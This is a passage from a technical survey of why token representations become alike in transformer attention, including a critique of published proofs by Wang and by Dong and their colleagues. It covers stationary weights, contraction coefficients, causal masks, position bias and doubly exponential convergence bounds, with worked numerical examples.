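Stationary weights are therefore useless for ranking the tokens of a masked model unless the walk changes. Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, needed such a ranking to decide which tokens' stored keys and values to delete to save memory. They used a version of PageRank in which the walker sometimes jumps to a new starting token, usually favoring recent ones, so that the weight doesn't all collect at the first token. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, most of the agreement between this ranking and the attention that tokens later received appeared after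 only a few moves.

Deleting half of the stored keys and values raised the model's average score on sixteen long-text tasks from 45.4 to 47.5, but deleting 90% lowered it to 36.9.

### When the common value is the plain mean

The tokens keep their original mean for every input only if the columns of A also sum to 1. All the stationary weights are then 1/n. Higham illustrates this with a four-by-four magic square, in which every row and column adds up to 34. Dividing by 34 gives a matrix whose rows and columns all sum to 1. After eight applications, the result differs from plain averaging by about 0.00003, and after sixteen by less than a billionth, measured by the largest column sum of absolute errors. The second eigenvalue is 0.26 in absolute value, so the second eight applications multiply the error by about 0.26^8, or 0.00002.

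The softmax fixes the row sums but not the column sums, so the total attention a token receives (its column sum) can differ from token to token. In the three-token example, the third token receives 1.87 and the first only 0.44.

### Inputs whose ratio never reaches zero

The stationary weights explain why the column (1, −2) is an exception to the theorem, with a ratio that stays at 3. Its weighted average is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2) = 0, so the shared component and the differences shrink at the same rate. The same can happen with any A when π·z is zero. The tokens still become equal, but the value they share tends to zero along with their differences.

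The proof misses the exception because of an error in its last lines. The squared size of the shared component is the squared size of Aᵗz minus the squared size of its differences, but Wang and colleagues subtract from the squared size of z instead. Their denominator therefore tends to the squared size of z, which is positive for any nonzero input. The correct denominator tends to n(π·z)², which can be zero. The theorem holds if we add the condition that π·z is not zero. In 2025, Wi and colleagues still state the result for all inputs.

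With two tokens, the exceptional inputs lie on a single line in the plane of all inputs. For a whole token matrix, the overall ratio fails to vanish only if π·z is zero for every feature. If an input is near the line but not on it, the ratio can rise before it vanishes. For (1, −1.9), the ratio starts at 3.2 and reaches 39 after three applications, because the mean passes close to zero as it converges to 0.033. After two more applications, the ratio is 0.5.

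### A single step can enlarge the differences

One averaging step can increase the variance, as in the earlier four-token example, and with more tokens the increase can be much larger. Take eight tokens with the values 1, −1 and six zeros. Four of them, including the first, give a weight of 0.9993 to the first token and 0.0001 to each of the others. The other four, including the second, give 0.9993 to the second token and 0.0001 to each of the others. After one application, four tokens are close to 1 and four are close to −1.

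The mean is zero before and after, so the whole column consists of token differences. Its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares, has risen from about 1.41 to about 2.83. With 512 tokens split in the same way, the norm would grow sixteenfold. The second eigenvalue in the eight-token example is 0.9992, so the differences then shrink slowly and are still larger than at the start after 866 applications.

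*Centered Self-Attention Layers* (2023) overlooks this possibility when it gives the largest singular value of an attention matrix as 1. The largest singular value is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a column's Euclidean length, and in the eight-token example it is at least 1.99. It equals 1 only if the columns of A also sum to 1. The largest eigenvalue is always 1, but eigenvalues determine long-run behavior and do not limit the stretch in a single step.

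The gap between the largest and smallest values, by contrast, never grows. In the eight-token example, it falls from 2 to 1.998. The Euclidean size of the differences among n values is at most √n/2 times the gap, which is 2.83 for eight tokens with a gap of 2. In the example, the size comes within a tenth of a percent of that limit in the first step, and further applications cannot take it above the limit because the gap never grows.

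## What happens when the attention matrix changes from layer to layer

A transformer computes a new attention matrix in every layer. If the layers did nothing else, a feature that starts as the column z would be A₁z after one layer, A₂A₁z after two and A_L…A₂A₁z after L. The Perron-Frobenius argument covers only powers of a single matrix, so it doesn't apply to this product. The tokens still become equal if the attention weights don't shrink towards zero too quickly with depth.

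### The gap in the product argument

Wang and colleagues prove in a corollary that the product of any L softmax matrices, which may differ from layer to layer, is also a low-pass filter. They show that the rows of the product B = A_L…A₁ sum to 1, because each factor leaves a column of ones unchanged, and that its entries are positive, because each is a sum of products of positive numbers. The theorem for a fixed matrix therefore applies to B.

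The corollary is correct, apart from the exceptional inputs described earlier, but it only covers a network that runs through the same L matrices in a loop. A low-pass filter, by definition, removes token differences when it is applied repeatedly, so the corollary is about B², B³ and so on. A deeper network with new matrices produces the sequence A₁, A₂A₁, A₃A₂A₁ and so on, and the corollary does not prove that this sequence makes the tokens equal.

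It need not do so. Let layer k use the matrix

A_k = (1 − 2^(−k)) I + 2^(−k) (1/n)**11**ᵀ

In layer k, the attention matrix A_k replaces each token's value with a weighted average of that value, with weight 1 − 2^(−k), and the mean of all the tokens, with weight 2^(−k). Every entry of A_k is positive and every row sums to 1, so A_k is a softmax matrix. The layer preserves the mean and multiplies every difference between tokens by 1 − 2^(−k).

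| Layers | Factor for the last layer | Share of the differences left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 0.875 | 32.8% |
| 5 | 0.969 | 29.8% |
| Limit | 1 | 28.9% |

About 29% of the differences between token representations survive at any depth. If a network instead cycled repeatedly through the first ten of these matrices, 8% would remain after the second pass and 2% after the third, in line with the corollary.

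A softmax can produce this sequence only if the scores grow without bound. With n tokens, a token's score with itself in layer k must exceed its score with any other token by log(n(2^k − 1) + 1). For four tokens, this gap is 1.6 in the first layer, 8.3 in the tenth and 71 in the hundredth.

### A floor under the attention weights

The missing condition is a floor, meaning a number ε > 0 that no attention weight falls below in any layer. To see why a floor is enough, we need a measure of how much one layer must reduce the spread, the gap between the largest and smallest values. The contraction coefficient does this by comparing the rows of A in pairs:

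τ(A) = 1 − min over i, i′ of Σⱼ min(Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢ′ⱼ)

The sum is the overlap of rows i and i′, the weight that both tokens place on the same sources. This weight contributes the same amount to both new values, so only the remaining weight, 1 − overlap, can make them differ. At worst, one token puts all of its remaining weight on the largest old value and the other puts all of its remaining weight on the smallest. The two new values therefore differ by at most (1 − overlap) times the old spread, and τ(A) is the value of 1 − overlap for the pair of rows that overlap least.

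For the rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), the overlap is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so τ is 0.4. This is the factor by which the gap shrank in the two-token example. For the three tokens with values 0, 1 and 2, τ is 0.53, and the first pass reduced the spread to 43% of its original size.

Contraction coefficients carry over to products of different matrices:

spread after L layers ≤ τ(A_L) · … · τ(A₁) · initial spread

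Second eigenvalues do not combine in this way. With three or more tokens, two matrices can each have a second eigenvalue of 0 while their product has a larger one.

If every weight is at least ε, any two rows overlap by at least nε, so τ is at most 1 − nε in every layer. The spread then shrinks at least as fast as (1 − nε)^L, however the matrices change. With four tokens and ε = 0.05, 31 layers reduce the spread to less than a thousandth of its initial value. In the counterexample, two rows overlap by only 2^(−k), so no bound below 1 holds for τ in every layer.

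The floor is sufficient for the differences between tokens to vanish, but not necessary. If we replace 2^(−k) in the counterexample with 1/(k + 1), the smallest weight still tends to zero and the scores still grow without bound, but much more slowly. The share of the differences left after L layers is then ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × L/(L + 1) = 1/(L + 1), which tends to zero, although 1% remains after 99 layers. For matrices of this form, the tokens become equal in the limit exactly when the shares taken from the mean add up to infinity. That sum is infinite for 1/(k + 1) but only 1 for 2^(−k).

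### Where the tokens agree

When the attention matrix changes between layers, no single set of stationary weights determines the common value. Let A have the rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), as before, and let B have the rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8). The stationary weights are (2/3, 1/3) for A and (1/3, 2/3) for B. Two tokens start with the values 3 and 0.

| Matrices, in order of use | Common value |
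|---|---|
| A, A, A, A, … | 2 |
| A, B, A, B, … | 1.71 |
| B, A, B, A, … | 1.29 |
| B, B, B, B, … | 1 |

Both matrices multiply the gap by 0.4, so the tokens converge equally fast in all four cases. The value they converge to depends on both the matrices and their order. The earliest layers affect this value most because they act while the tokens still differ.

In their 2023 paper on graph attention, Wu and colleagues report that Guangtao Wang, Rex Ying, Jing Huang and Jure Leskovec claimed in 2019 that oversmoothing is inevitable in graph attention networks. The 2019 proof assumed that the attention matrices of all layers have the same stationary weights. These weights generally differ between layers because each matrix depends on the current features.

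### Proving the floor when the weights depend on the features

A floor on the attention weights is harder to prove than to assume, because the weights depend on the features, which depend on all the earlier weights. Wu and colleagues prove it in four steps for networks in which each node attends to its neighbours in a graph. These networks include transformers without a mask.

1. **Bounded trajectories.** The entries of the token matrix stay below some constant at every depth. Averaging cannot enlarge the largest entry, and the proof assumes that the accumulated product of the layers' weight matrices, taken with absolute values, stays bounded too. It also assumes that the activation function never makes a number larger in size or changes its sign.
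2. **Common connectivity.** Bounded features give bounded scores. If all scores lie between −α and α, each of n weights in a row is at least 1/(n e^(2α)). One floor ε therefore holds for every link in every layer, so attention can weaken a link but cannot cut it.
3. **Ergodicity.** The product of the attention matrices approaches a matrix with identical rows. A single matrix may contain zeros where nodes have no link, but over a fixed number of layers T, every node's content reaches every other node. Each entry in the product of such a block is at least ε^T. A standard theorem then gives convergence if the ratios of the smallest to the largest entry, one for each block, add up to infinity. In the counterexample, they add up to a finite number.
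4. **Joint spectral radius.** This is the fastest average growth per factor that long products of matrices from a given set can achieve. For the action of the attention matrices on token differences, it is below 1. The differences therefore stay below C qᵗ after t layers, for some constants C and q < 1, whichever matrices from the set the network uses.

The exponential rate also holds with smooth activation functions such as GELU. For ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, the proof works only if negative inputs keep occurring as depth grows.

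The first step relies on an assumption about the weights. If the value weights enlarge the token vectors from layer to layer, the scores can grow too, and the floor can disappear. The theorem does not cover such networks, though their tokens may still become alike.

Wu and colleagues expected attention to smooth more slowly than a graph convolution, which uses fixed weights. They proved that their upper bound q for attention is at least as large as the known rate for a graph convolution, but this is weak evidence because q has to cover every matrix in the set, including the one with fixed, equal weights. Their experiments with 128-layer networks trained on six graph datasets are more informative. Token differences fell exponentially in both kinds of network, but markedly faster in the graph convolutions.

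### Masks and the token that reaches all others

The graphs in that proof have links that work in both directions. A causal mask allows attention in one direction only, so later tokens can never influence earlier ones. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) shows that the tokens still become equal if at least one token can reach all the others.

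The attention mask defines a graph with an arrow from token j to token i whenever i may attend to j. A centre is a token with a path of arrows to every other token. Content moves along one arrow per layer, and the radius r is the number of layers it takes for a centre's content to reach the farthest token. If there are several centres, r is the smallest such number.

The theorem covers an attention-only network and makes three assumptions. Every token may attend to itself, the query and key weights stay below a fixed size, and the accumulated product of the value weights stays bounded. Then a floor ε exists for all the weights that the mask allows, and

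size of the token differences after t layers ≤ C(1 − ε^r)^(t/r)

This formula follows from the contraction coefficient. Within r layers, the centre's content reaches every token along some path of allowed links. If the path is shorter than r, the content can stay at a token for the remaining steps, because tokens attend to themselves. Each step has a weight of at least ε, so after r layers every token takes at least ε^r of its new value from the centre. Any two rows of the r-layer product therefore overlap by at least ε^r, and each block of r layers multiplies the spread by at most 1 − ε^r. A stack of t layers contains about t/r such blocks. The published proof treats high and low values of the centre separately, which strictly gives only half of ε^r, but the overlap argument gives the stated rate.

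| Mask | Centre | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | Every token | 1 |
| Causal | First token | 1 |
| Causal, limited to the latest w tokens | First token | (n − 1)/(w − 1), rounded up |
| Two groups that cannot attend to each other | None | None |

In the last case, the theorem does not apply to the whole sequence. Each group can converge to its own value, leaving the groups different from each other. The theorem also omits layer normalization, which Wu and colleagues show can prevent the collapse for some value weights.

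### Why the first token wins under a causal mask

Repeatedly applying one causal attention matrix makes every token's value converge to the first token's, because a random walker that follows the attention weights never leaves the first token once it gets there. The same holds when the matrix changes from layer to layer, if every later token always gives the first a weight of at least ε. That weight is the walker's chance of jumping to the first token, so the probability that it is still elsewhere after t layers is at most (1 − ε)ᵗ.

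*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends this to every position. It shows that after t layers, the share of any token's content that comes from input token j is at most C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ. At each step, a walker at position j or later moves to each of the j − 1 tokens before j with probability at least ε, and it cannot return from there. The bound therefore shrinks faster for later input tokens.

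The analysis also covers prefix masks, which let the first K tokens attend to one another and let all later tokens attend to them. The influence of every token outside the prefix then vanishes, but each of the K prefix tokens keeps a share that does not tend to zero.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) gives an exact formula for the case where each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. Let x be a position in a long text, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. After H layers, the density of influence on the last token is

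(1/(H − 1)!) · (ln(1/x))^(H−1)

For one layer this is 1 everywhere, so all positions count equally. For more layers it rises without limit towards the start. In each layer, the walker moves to a random point between the start and its current position, so its position after H layers is a product of H random fractions. Integrating the formula gives the share of influence that comes from the first tenth of the text:

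| Layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share from the first tenth | 10% | 33% | 60% | 80% | 92% | 97% |

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* presents this concentration as the true origin of attention sinks, which are tokens, often the first, that receive very large attention weights whatever they contain. The formula does not support so strong a claim, because it describes influence accumulated over many layers, while a sink is a large weight within one layer. The model behind the formula also contains no sinks, since the weights within each row are equal.

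Wu and colleagues have somewhat better evidence for a link. They cite earlier observations that sinks appear at the first token of the whole text under a sliding window, and at all the prefix tokens under a prefix mask. In both cases, these tokens are the centres of the graph. The match is suggestive, but it does not explain how training produces the large weights.

### Why local windows slow the process

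Some language models limit attention to a window of recent tokens, mainly to save computation. A token far into the text then receives content from the first token only through intermediate tokens. With 10,001 tokens and a window of 1,001, content from the first token takes ten layers to reach the last.

The table covers nine tokens, each of which attends equally to every token the mask allows. It gives the share of the ninth token's value that still comes from tokens other than the first.

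| Layers | Full causal mask | Window of three tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 100% |
| 4 | 29% | 99% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 21% |

The window has a radius of (9 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 4. After four layers, exactly one path leads from the first token to the ninth, with weight (1/3)⁴ = 1/81, or 1.2%. This is the ε^r in the theorem. The bound guarantees only this much progress every four layers, but the true share falls much faster once many paths connect the two tokens.

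In the long run, each layer roughly halves the remaining share under both masks, because the second token always splits its attention evenly between itself and the first token. In this example, the window delays the collapse but doesn't change its eventual rate.

Wu and colleagues infer from their bound that a larger radius should slow the collapse. A weaker upper bound cannot prove this by itself, but the example and their measurements of attention-only networks both show the effect. They describe a trade-off, because a larger radius also means that the network needs more layers to combine information from the whole sequence, and until then some distant tokens cannot affect each other at all.

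### Position encodings pull towards recent tokens

Many language models also favour nearby tokens through their position encodings. ALiBi subtracts m times the distance between two tokens from their score, where m is a fixed positive number. Within one layer, the weight on a token x places back then falls roughly like e^(−mx). Over many layers, a second effect works against this decay, because the number of paths between two tokens grows with their distance. Wu and colleagues show that, up to constant factors, the influence of a token x places back is

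(number of ways to choose x items from t + x) · e^(−mx)

This expression peaks at about x = t/(e^m − 1), so the most influential token lies further back in deeper networks. If token content does not affect the scores, the walker moves back by an average of 1/(e^m − 1) tokens per layer until it nears the start. For m = 0.8, the value in the paper's experiments, this is 0.82 tokens. After a hundred layers, the peak would be about 82 tokens back, and the walker would need roughly 1,200 layers to cross a text of 1,000 tokens. The first token still dominates in the limit of infinite depth, but a network of realistic depth would be far from that limit.

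Rotary position encoding (RoPE) rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, so that attention scores depend on relative distance. Under restrictive conditions on these angles, Wu and colleagues find a similar competition, with a much weaker bias towards recent tokens. They also trained small attention-only networks to find a matching item among eight and report its label, using training data with no positional bias. Deeper networks were more strongly biased towards earlier items, whichever encoding they used.

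Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, let each token keep part of its old value, as a residual connection does. Their matrix for layer t is

R_t = (1 − λ_t) I + λ_t A_t

where A_t is a causal attention matrix and λ_t, between 0 and 1, is the share that comes from attention. They assume bounded query and key weights, limited growth through the value weights and a bounded effect of position on the scores. All influence then collapses onto the first token if the shares λ_t add up to infinity, and some influence remains with later tokens if the sum is finite. The counterexample at the start of this section has the same form, with λ_t = 2^(−t) and plain averaging in place of causal attention. A constant share, however small, still leads to collapse.

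Real models have finitely many layers, so the theorem doesn't establish how close they come to collapse. Herasimchyk and colleagues therefore estimated λ_t in ten language models with 28 to 80 layers and multiplied the matrices R_t to predict how much each input token influences the last position. They compared this prediction with how much small changes to each token's input vector affected the probability of the predicted next word. They measured error as the average distance, as a fraction of the text's length, that influence would have to move to make the two profiles match. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and text collection, the error was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 with λ_t fixed at one half, and 0.09 with the estimated λ_t. The measured influence was often highest near both ends of the text and lower in the middle, whereas the prediction from attention alone assigned nearly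 all of it to the first token.

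## How token features and attention weights set the speed

Token features affect how many layers attention takes to make token representations alike, even where they cannot prevent it, because the features and the query and key weights together determine the attention scores.

### A rate based on the largest score

Wang and colleagues give a rate in terms of the logit bound α, the largest absolute value among the scores that enter the softmax. According to their Theorem 3, a single head changes the size of the token differences by a factor of at most

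√( n e^(2α) / (e^(2α) + n − 1) ) · ‖W_V‖

Here ‖W_V‖ is the largest factor by which the value weights can stretch a vector. The proof has three steps.

1. The differences after the layer depend only on the differences R before it, so it is enough to bound the size of ARW_V once its mean is subtracted.
2. Subtracting the mean cannot lengthen a column. The most that A can stretch a column is the square root of its largest row sum times its largest column sum. Every row sums to 1, which leaves the square root of the largest column sum.
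3. A weight is as large as possible when its own score is α and every other score in the row is −α. It then equals e^(2α)/(e^(2α) + n − 1). A column contains n weights, so its sum is at most n times this.

The square root in the theorem is never below 1, because n e^(2α) exceeds e^(2α) + n − 1 by (n − 1)(e^(2α) − 1), which cannot be negative. At α = 0, all the scores are zero, so attention is uniform and one layer removes every difference between tokens, yet the formula gives a factor of 1. With α = 2 and 197 tokens, the number in the DeiT image models, the factor is about 6.6.

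The second step causes the problem at small α because it bounds what A does to any column, including a constant one, which A never shrinks. But the columns of R sum to zero, so subtracting 1/n from every entry of A does not change AR. Each entry of the new matrix is at most (e^(2α) − 1)/n in absolute value, so the matrix stretches a column by a factor of at most e^(2α) − 1. This factor is 0 at α = 0 and stays below 1 while α is below about 0.35.

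For large α, a factor above 1 can be realistic. In the earlier example with eight tokens in two groups, one layer doubled the size of the differences, and Theorem 3 allows a factor of 2.83.

The theorem therefore guarantees shrinking differences only if the value weights are small. For 197 tokens, ‖W_V‖ must be below 0.15 when α = 2, and below 1/√n, or 0.07, for the guarantee to hold for every α. Value weights this small shrink the shared component too. If W_V is 0.05 times the identity matrix, it multiplies both the differences and the shared component by 0.05, which leaves their ratio unchanged. So even where Theorem 3 guarantees shrinking differences, it does not show that the ratio in the definition of a low-pass filter falls.

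Wang and colleagues removed the residual connections from a trained 12-layer DeiT-S and compared it with the theorem, both with and without the feed-forward layers. The differences fell roughly exponentially with depth, which they describe as consistent with the theorem. They calculated each layer's limit from the differences measured in the layer before, so the comparison tests one step at a time and does not test whether the formula predicts the exponential fall.

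### A rate that is always below 1

The contraction coefficient τ(A), the largest fraction of the spread that one application of A can leave, gives a more useful rate. Scores between −α and α put a floor ε of e^(−2α)/n under the weights, so the earlier bound τ(A) ≤ 1 − nε becomes

τ(A) ≤ 1 − e^(−2α)

The number of tokens cancels out. The table compares this with Theorem 3 for value weights equal to the identity matrix, assuming α is the same in all 12 layers.

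| α | Theorem 3 factor, 197 tokens | 1 − e^(−2α) | Most spread left after 12 layers, by this bound | Spread left in the two-group example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.63 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.86 | 17% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 6.6 | 0.98 | 80% | 64% |
| 4 | 13.6 | 0.9997 | 99.6% | 99.2% |

The last column comes from tokens in two equal groups. Each token has a score of α with its own group and −α with the other, and tokens in the same group start with the same value. Each layer multiplies the gap between the groups by (e^(2α) − 1)/(e^(2α) + 1), which equals tanh α. No other pattern of scores with the same α can preserve more of the spread, so at α = 2 the maximum left after 12 layers is 64%, below the 80% that the simpler bound allows.

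With other value weights, the largest distance between any two tokens is multiplied by at most (1 − e^(−2α))‖W_V‖. At α = 0.5, this distance therefore shrinks whenever ‖W_V‖ is below 1.58. Theorem 3 requires ‖W_V‖ below 0.61 for 197 tokens.

### Token norms, weights and temperature

For dot-product attention, Wang and colleagues bound α by

α ≤ (length of the longest token vector)² · ‖W_QW_Kᵀ‖ / √d

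The length is squared because each score multiplies two token vectors. Doubling every token vector therefore quadruples the scores. If α was 0.5, it becomes 2, and the simpler bound then allows 80% of the spread to remain after 12 layers, up from 0.4%. Doubling both W_Q and W_K has the same effect on the scores.

Temperature divides all the scores before the softmax, so a higher temperature lowers α and makes attention more even. Wu and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on masks, treat the usual square-root divisor as a temperature and conclude that a larger one should make tokens collapse faster. They infer this from an upper bound, and the conclusion doesn't hold for every attention matrix. Suppose there are two tokens, and both give the first token a higher score than the second. The difference is 4 for the first token and 1 for the second. One layer leaves 25% of the gap between them. Halving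 the temperature doubles both score differences, and one layer then leaves only 12%, because both tokens now draw nearly everything from the first token.

The speed therefore depends on how much the rows of A differ from one another, and large scores make a large difference possible without guaranteeing it. Wang and colleagues unintentionally provide an extreme case when they extend Theorem 3 to what they call logistic attention, where the score of token i with token j is

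xᵢ·u_Q + xⱼ·u_K + b

for two learned vectors u_Q and u_K and a number b. The first and last terms are the same for every j, so they multiply all the exponentials in row i by the same factor, and the softmax cancels it. All rows of A are then identical, and a single layer makes all tokens equal however large α is. Theorem 3 would still allow the differences to grow.

### Why the process speeds up

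That cancellation also explains why attention smooths faster as the tokens become more alike, an effect that a fixed matrix cannot show. Dong and colleagues write the token matrix as X = **1**xᵀ + R, where x is a vector common to all tokens. They call R the residual, and if x is the mean token vector, R is the token differences. Let W_QK stand for W_QW_Kᵀ and d_qk for the length of the queries and keys. Multiplying out the scores gives four parts:

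- a number that is the same for every pair of tokens;
- a part that depends only on the token that is attending;
- a part that depends only on the token it attends to;
- E = R W_QK Rᵀ / √d_qk, which depends on both.

The first two parts add a constant to each row, which doesn't change the softmax output. The third is the same in every row, so only E can make the rows of A differ.

E contains R twice, so halving all the differences divides E by four. The layer averages the tokens using these nearly identical rows of attention weights, so the output differences are roughly the differences between rows multiplied by the differences between tokens. Once the tokens are close, each layer therefore roughly cubes their differences, in the sense that halving the input differences makes the output differences about eight times smaller.

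The table shows how much this matters in the three-token example with values 0, 1 and 2 and all weights equal to 1. It gives the largest value minus the smallest.

| Passes | First matrix reused | Matrix recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.073 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.000067 |
| 4 | 0.048 | 0.00000000000005 |

With a fixed attention matrix, each pass shrinks the gap between values to about 38% of its previous size. If the matrix is recomputed on each pass, then once the values are close, the number of zeros after the decimal point in the gap roughly triples with each pass.

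This acceleration requires every token to attend to all the others, a condition that Wu and colleagues point out in the proof by Dong and colleagues. Under a causal mask, the rows of the attention matrix differ even when all the scores are equal, because the first token averages over one token and the second over two. As the first two tokens become alike, the second divides its attention more evenly between them, so each pass only halves the gap. With a mask added to the same example, the gap starts at 1 and is still 0.13 after four passes. The tokens of a causally masked attention-only network become equal exponentially fast, but not doubly exponentially.

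### The doubly exponential theorem

Theorem 2.2 of Dong and colleagues turns the argument into a bound for L layers of single-head attention:

‖R_L‖ ≤ (4β/√d_qk)^((3^L − 1)/2) · ‖R₀‖^(3^L)

R₀ is the residual of the input and R_L is the residual of the output. The norm of a matrix here is the square root of the product of its largest column sum and its largest row sum, both taken over absolute values. In every layer, the largest column sum of W_QK times the norm of W_V is at most β. Convergence is doubly exponential because the exponent 3^L grows exponentially with depth.

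Dong and colleagues state that the bound guarantees convergence when 4β is below √d_qk and the starting residual is small. With d_qk = 64 and β = 1, the first condition holds because 4 is below 8. The bound then depends heavily on the starting residual.

| Layers | Start at 1 | Start at 1.4 | Start at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.37 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 1.29 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 1.08 | 16,384 |
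| 4 | 0.0000000000009 | 0.62 | 2 trillion |

The two conditions are equivalent. The bound tends to zero exactly when ‖R₀‖² is below √d_qk/(4β), so the starting residual in this example must be below 1.41. Kalvakolanu (2026), in *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention*, quotes the theorem with the starting residual to the first power, which hides this requirement.

Few realistic inputs meet this condition. If 100 tokens have 64 features each, and all entries of the residual are 1 or −1, the absolute values sum to 100 in each column and 64 in each row, and the norm is 80. The theorem therefore applies only to tokens that are already almost equal, or to networks with very small weights. Dong and colleagues call their estimate pessimistic and report convergence far outside the guaranteed region.

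For a layer with H heads, Hβ replaces β, because in the worst case the differences from all the heads add up. With eight heads and d_qk = 64, β must be below 0.25 to meet the paper's first condition.

In one experiment, Dong and colleagues tested the predicted effect of the weights. They trained a one-layer transformer to move two points along opposite arcs of a circle by predicting the next position of each. They then fed the layer its own predictions repeatedly, which is equivalent to stacking copies of it. Without residual connections or a feed-forward layer, the two points converged instead of following their arcs. Convergence slowed as the hidden dimension rose from 32 to 128, and at 128 it was hardly visible. They attribute this to the larger β of wider layers, but width also changes other things, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of β.

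Norms also describe the effect of weights only roughly. Kalvakolanu replaced the attention weights of GPT-2, a small language model, with approximations that kept an eighth of their rank. This lowered the effective rank of the token vectors at layer 8 from 3.16 to 2.93. Scaling down the full value and output weights to the same norm as the approximations lowered it only to 3.12. The change in norm accounted for about 17% of the effect, and most of the rest came from the directions that the approximation removed. The test used a few sentences and a complete model with residual connections, so it is weak evidence about the speed of pure attention. It suggests, however, that two sets of weights with equal norms can differ in how well they preserve token differences.

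### The dispute over the proof

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues raise three objections to the original proof.

The first concerns a lemma that uses 1 + 2x as an upper bound on eˣ. The bound holds only for x between 0 and about 1.26. At x = 2, for example, eˣ is 7.4 and 1 + 2x is 5. Dong and colleagues confirmed to Wang and colleagues that they had left out the assumption that any two entries in the same row of E differ by at most 1.

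The second is that the proof multiplies an inequality by R and W_V as if neither had negative entries, but a nonzero residual whose columns sum to zero always has negative entries. Dong and colleagues proposed taking absolute values, which repairs the step because the bound on the difference between rows holds in absolute value and the norms ignore signs. Wang and colleagues wrote that they still had difficulty following the neighbouring lines.

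The third objection is a counterexample. The proof multiplies each token's error factor by a shared row of weights, then bounds the largest column sum of the result by the largest error factor times the norms of R and W_V. With error factors of 2 and 3, weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and identity matrices for R and W_V, the first column sums to 2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.8 = 4, which exceeds the bound of 3. The bound fails because it counts only the largest error, while the column sum adds up the errors of all tokens.

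In a revised version of the paper, which *Lambda-Skip Connections* (2024) dates to 2023, Dong and colleagues multiply β by a term γ that depends on the attention entries. The theorem's condition becomes 4γβ < √d_qk. The new term allows for the extra growth in the counterexample, but it makes the theorem harder to use because nobody can check the condition from the weights alone. The main text gives a simplified statement of the result that does not mention the limit of 1 on differences within a row of E.

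Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard (2026), in *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis*, prove a related cubic bound for a different kind of attention, so their work does not repair the proof for softmax. Sinkhorn's algorithm alternately rescales the rows and columns of the attention matrix until both sum to 1. For one head, they obtain

‖R′‖ ≤ λβ/√(n d_qk) · ‖R‖³

where R′ is the residual after the layer, λ is at most 1, β limits the product of the weight norms, and ‖·‖ is the ordinary spectral norm. They derive it from a first-order approximation that is accurate only when the scores are close to zero.

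Lapenna and colleagues trained a transformer to classify news articles and found that the product of its attention matrices lost rank much later with Sinkhorn's algorithm than with softmax. The bounds do not explain the delay, since they are doubly exponential for both kinds of attention. The researchers note that Sinkhorn attention is spread more evenly across tokens than softmax attention, which by itself would tend to speed up smoothing. The delay may occur because fixed column sums prevent all tokens from attending to the same few tokens, a pattern that would make the rows alike.

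The cubic rate for softmax does not depend on any of the disputed steps, because a short argument proves it in a different norm. Let D be the largest distance between any two tokens. If we hold the tokens fixed and move one query, the average that the head computes changes at a rate given by the weighted covariance of the tokens, which is their variance if there is only one feature. Numbers within an interval of length D have a variance of at most D²/4, and this limits the covariance in every direction. Any two tokens differ by at most D, so after the layer

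D′ ≤ ‖W_V‖ ‖W_QK‖ / (4√d_qk) · D³

This inequality holds for scores of any size. In the three-token example, the coefficient is 1/4, so a gap of 0.85 can be at most 0.15 after the next pass. The actual gap was 0.073.

With both weight norms equal to 1 and d_qk = 64, the inequality guarantees collapse when D is below 5.7. Two tokens whose 64 features vary independently by about 1 around a common mean are typically about 11 apart, so this condition still excludes many inputs, but it is far less strict than the original one. If the value weights are the identity matrix, larger distances also shrink, because the contraction coefficient is below 1. The distance then falls at least exponentially until it is below the threshold, after which the cubic rate applies.

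### Longer contexts

The bound 1 − e^(−2α) does not depend on the number of tokens, but it describes the worst case. If α stays fixed while the text gets longer, attention has to spread over more tokens. At α = 2, one token can receive at most 22% of another's attention in a sequence of 197 tokens, and at most 0.5% in a sequence of 10,000.

When the scores are independent of the values, averaging over more tokens removes more of the differences. If the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, one layer with n tokens shrinks differences to about √((e − 1)/n) of their original size, which is 9% for 197 tokens and 1.3% for 10,000. For 197 tokens, the largest of the 38,809 scores is typically about 4.2 in absolute value, so the worst-case bound would allow more than 99.9% of the spread to remain.

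*Mind the Gap* (2024), by Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, studies this kind of collapse. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) describes it as rank collapse in width, where "width" means the number of tokens, not the number of features. The paper distinguishes this collapse, which occurs within a single attention layer as the context grows, from the collapse with depth that Dong and colleagues analysed.

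Several methods counteract the spreading by multiplying all the scores by a number s that grows with n. In a simplified model of attention, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, find a threshold when s grows like log n. If s grows more slowly, all tokens collapse to a single direction. If it grows faster, attention approaches the identity matrix, and the tokens no longer exchange information. At the threshold, attention remains selective and depends on content.

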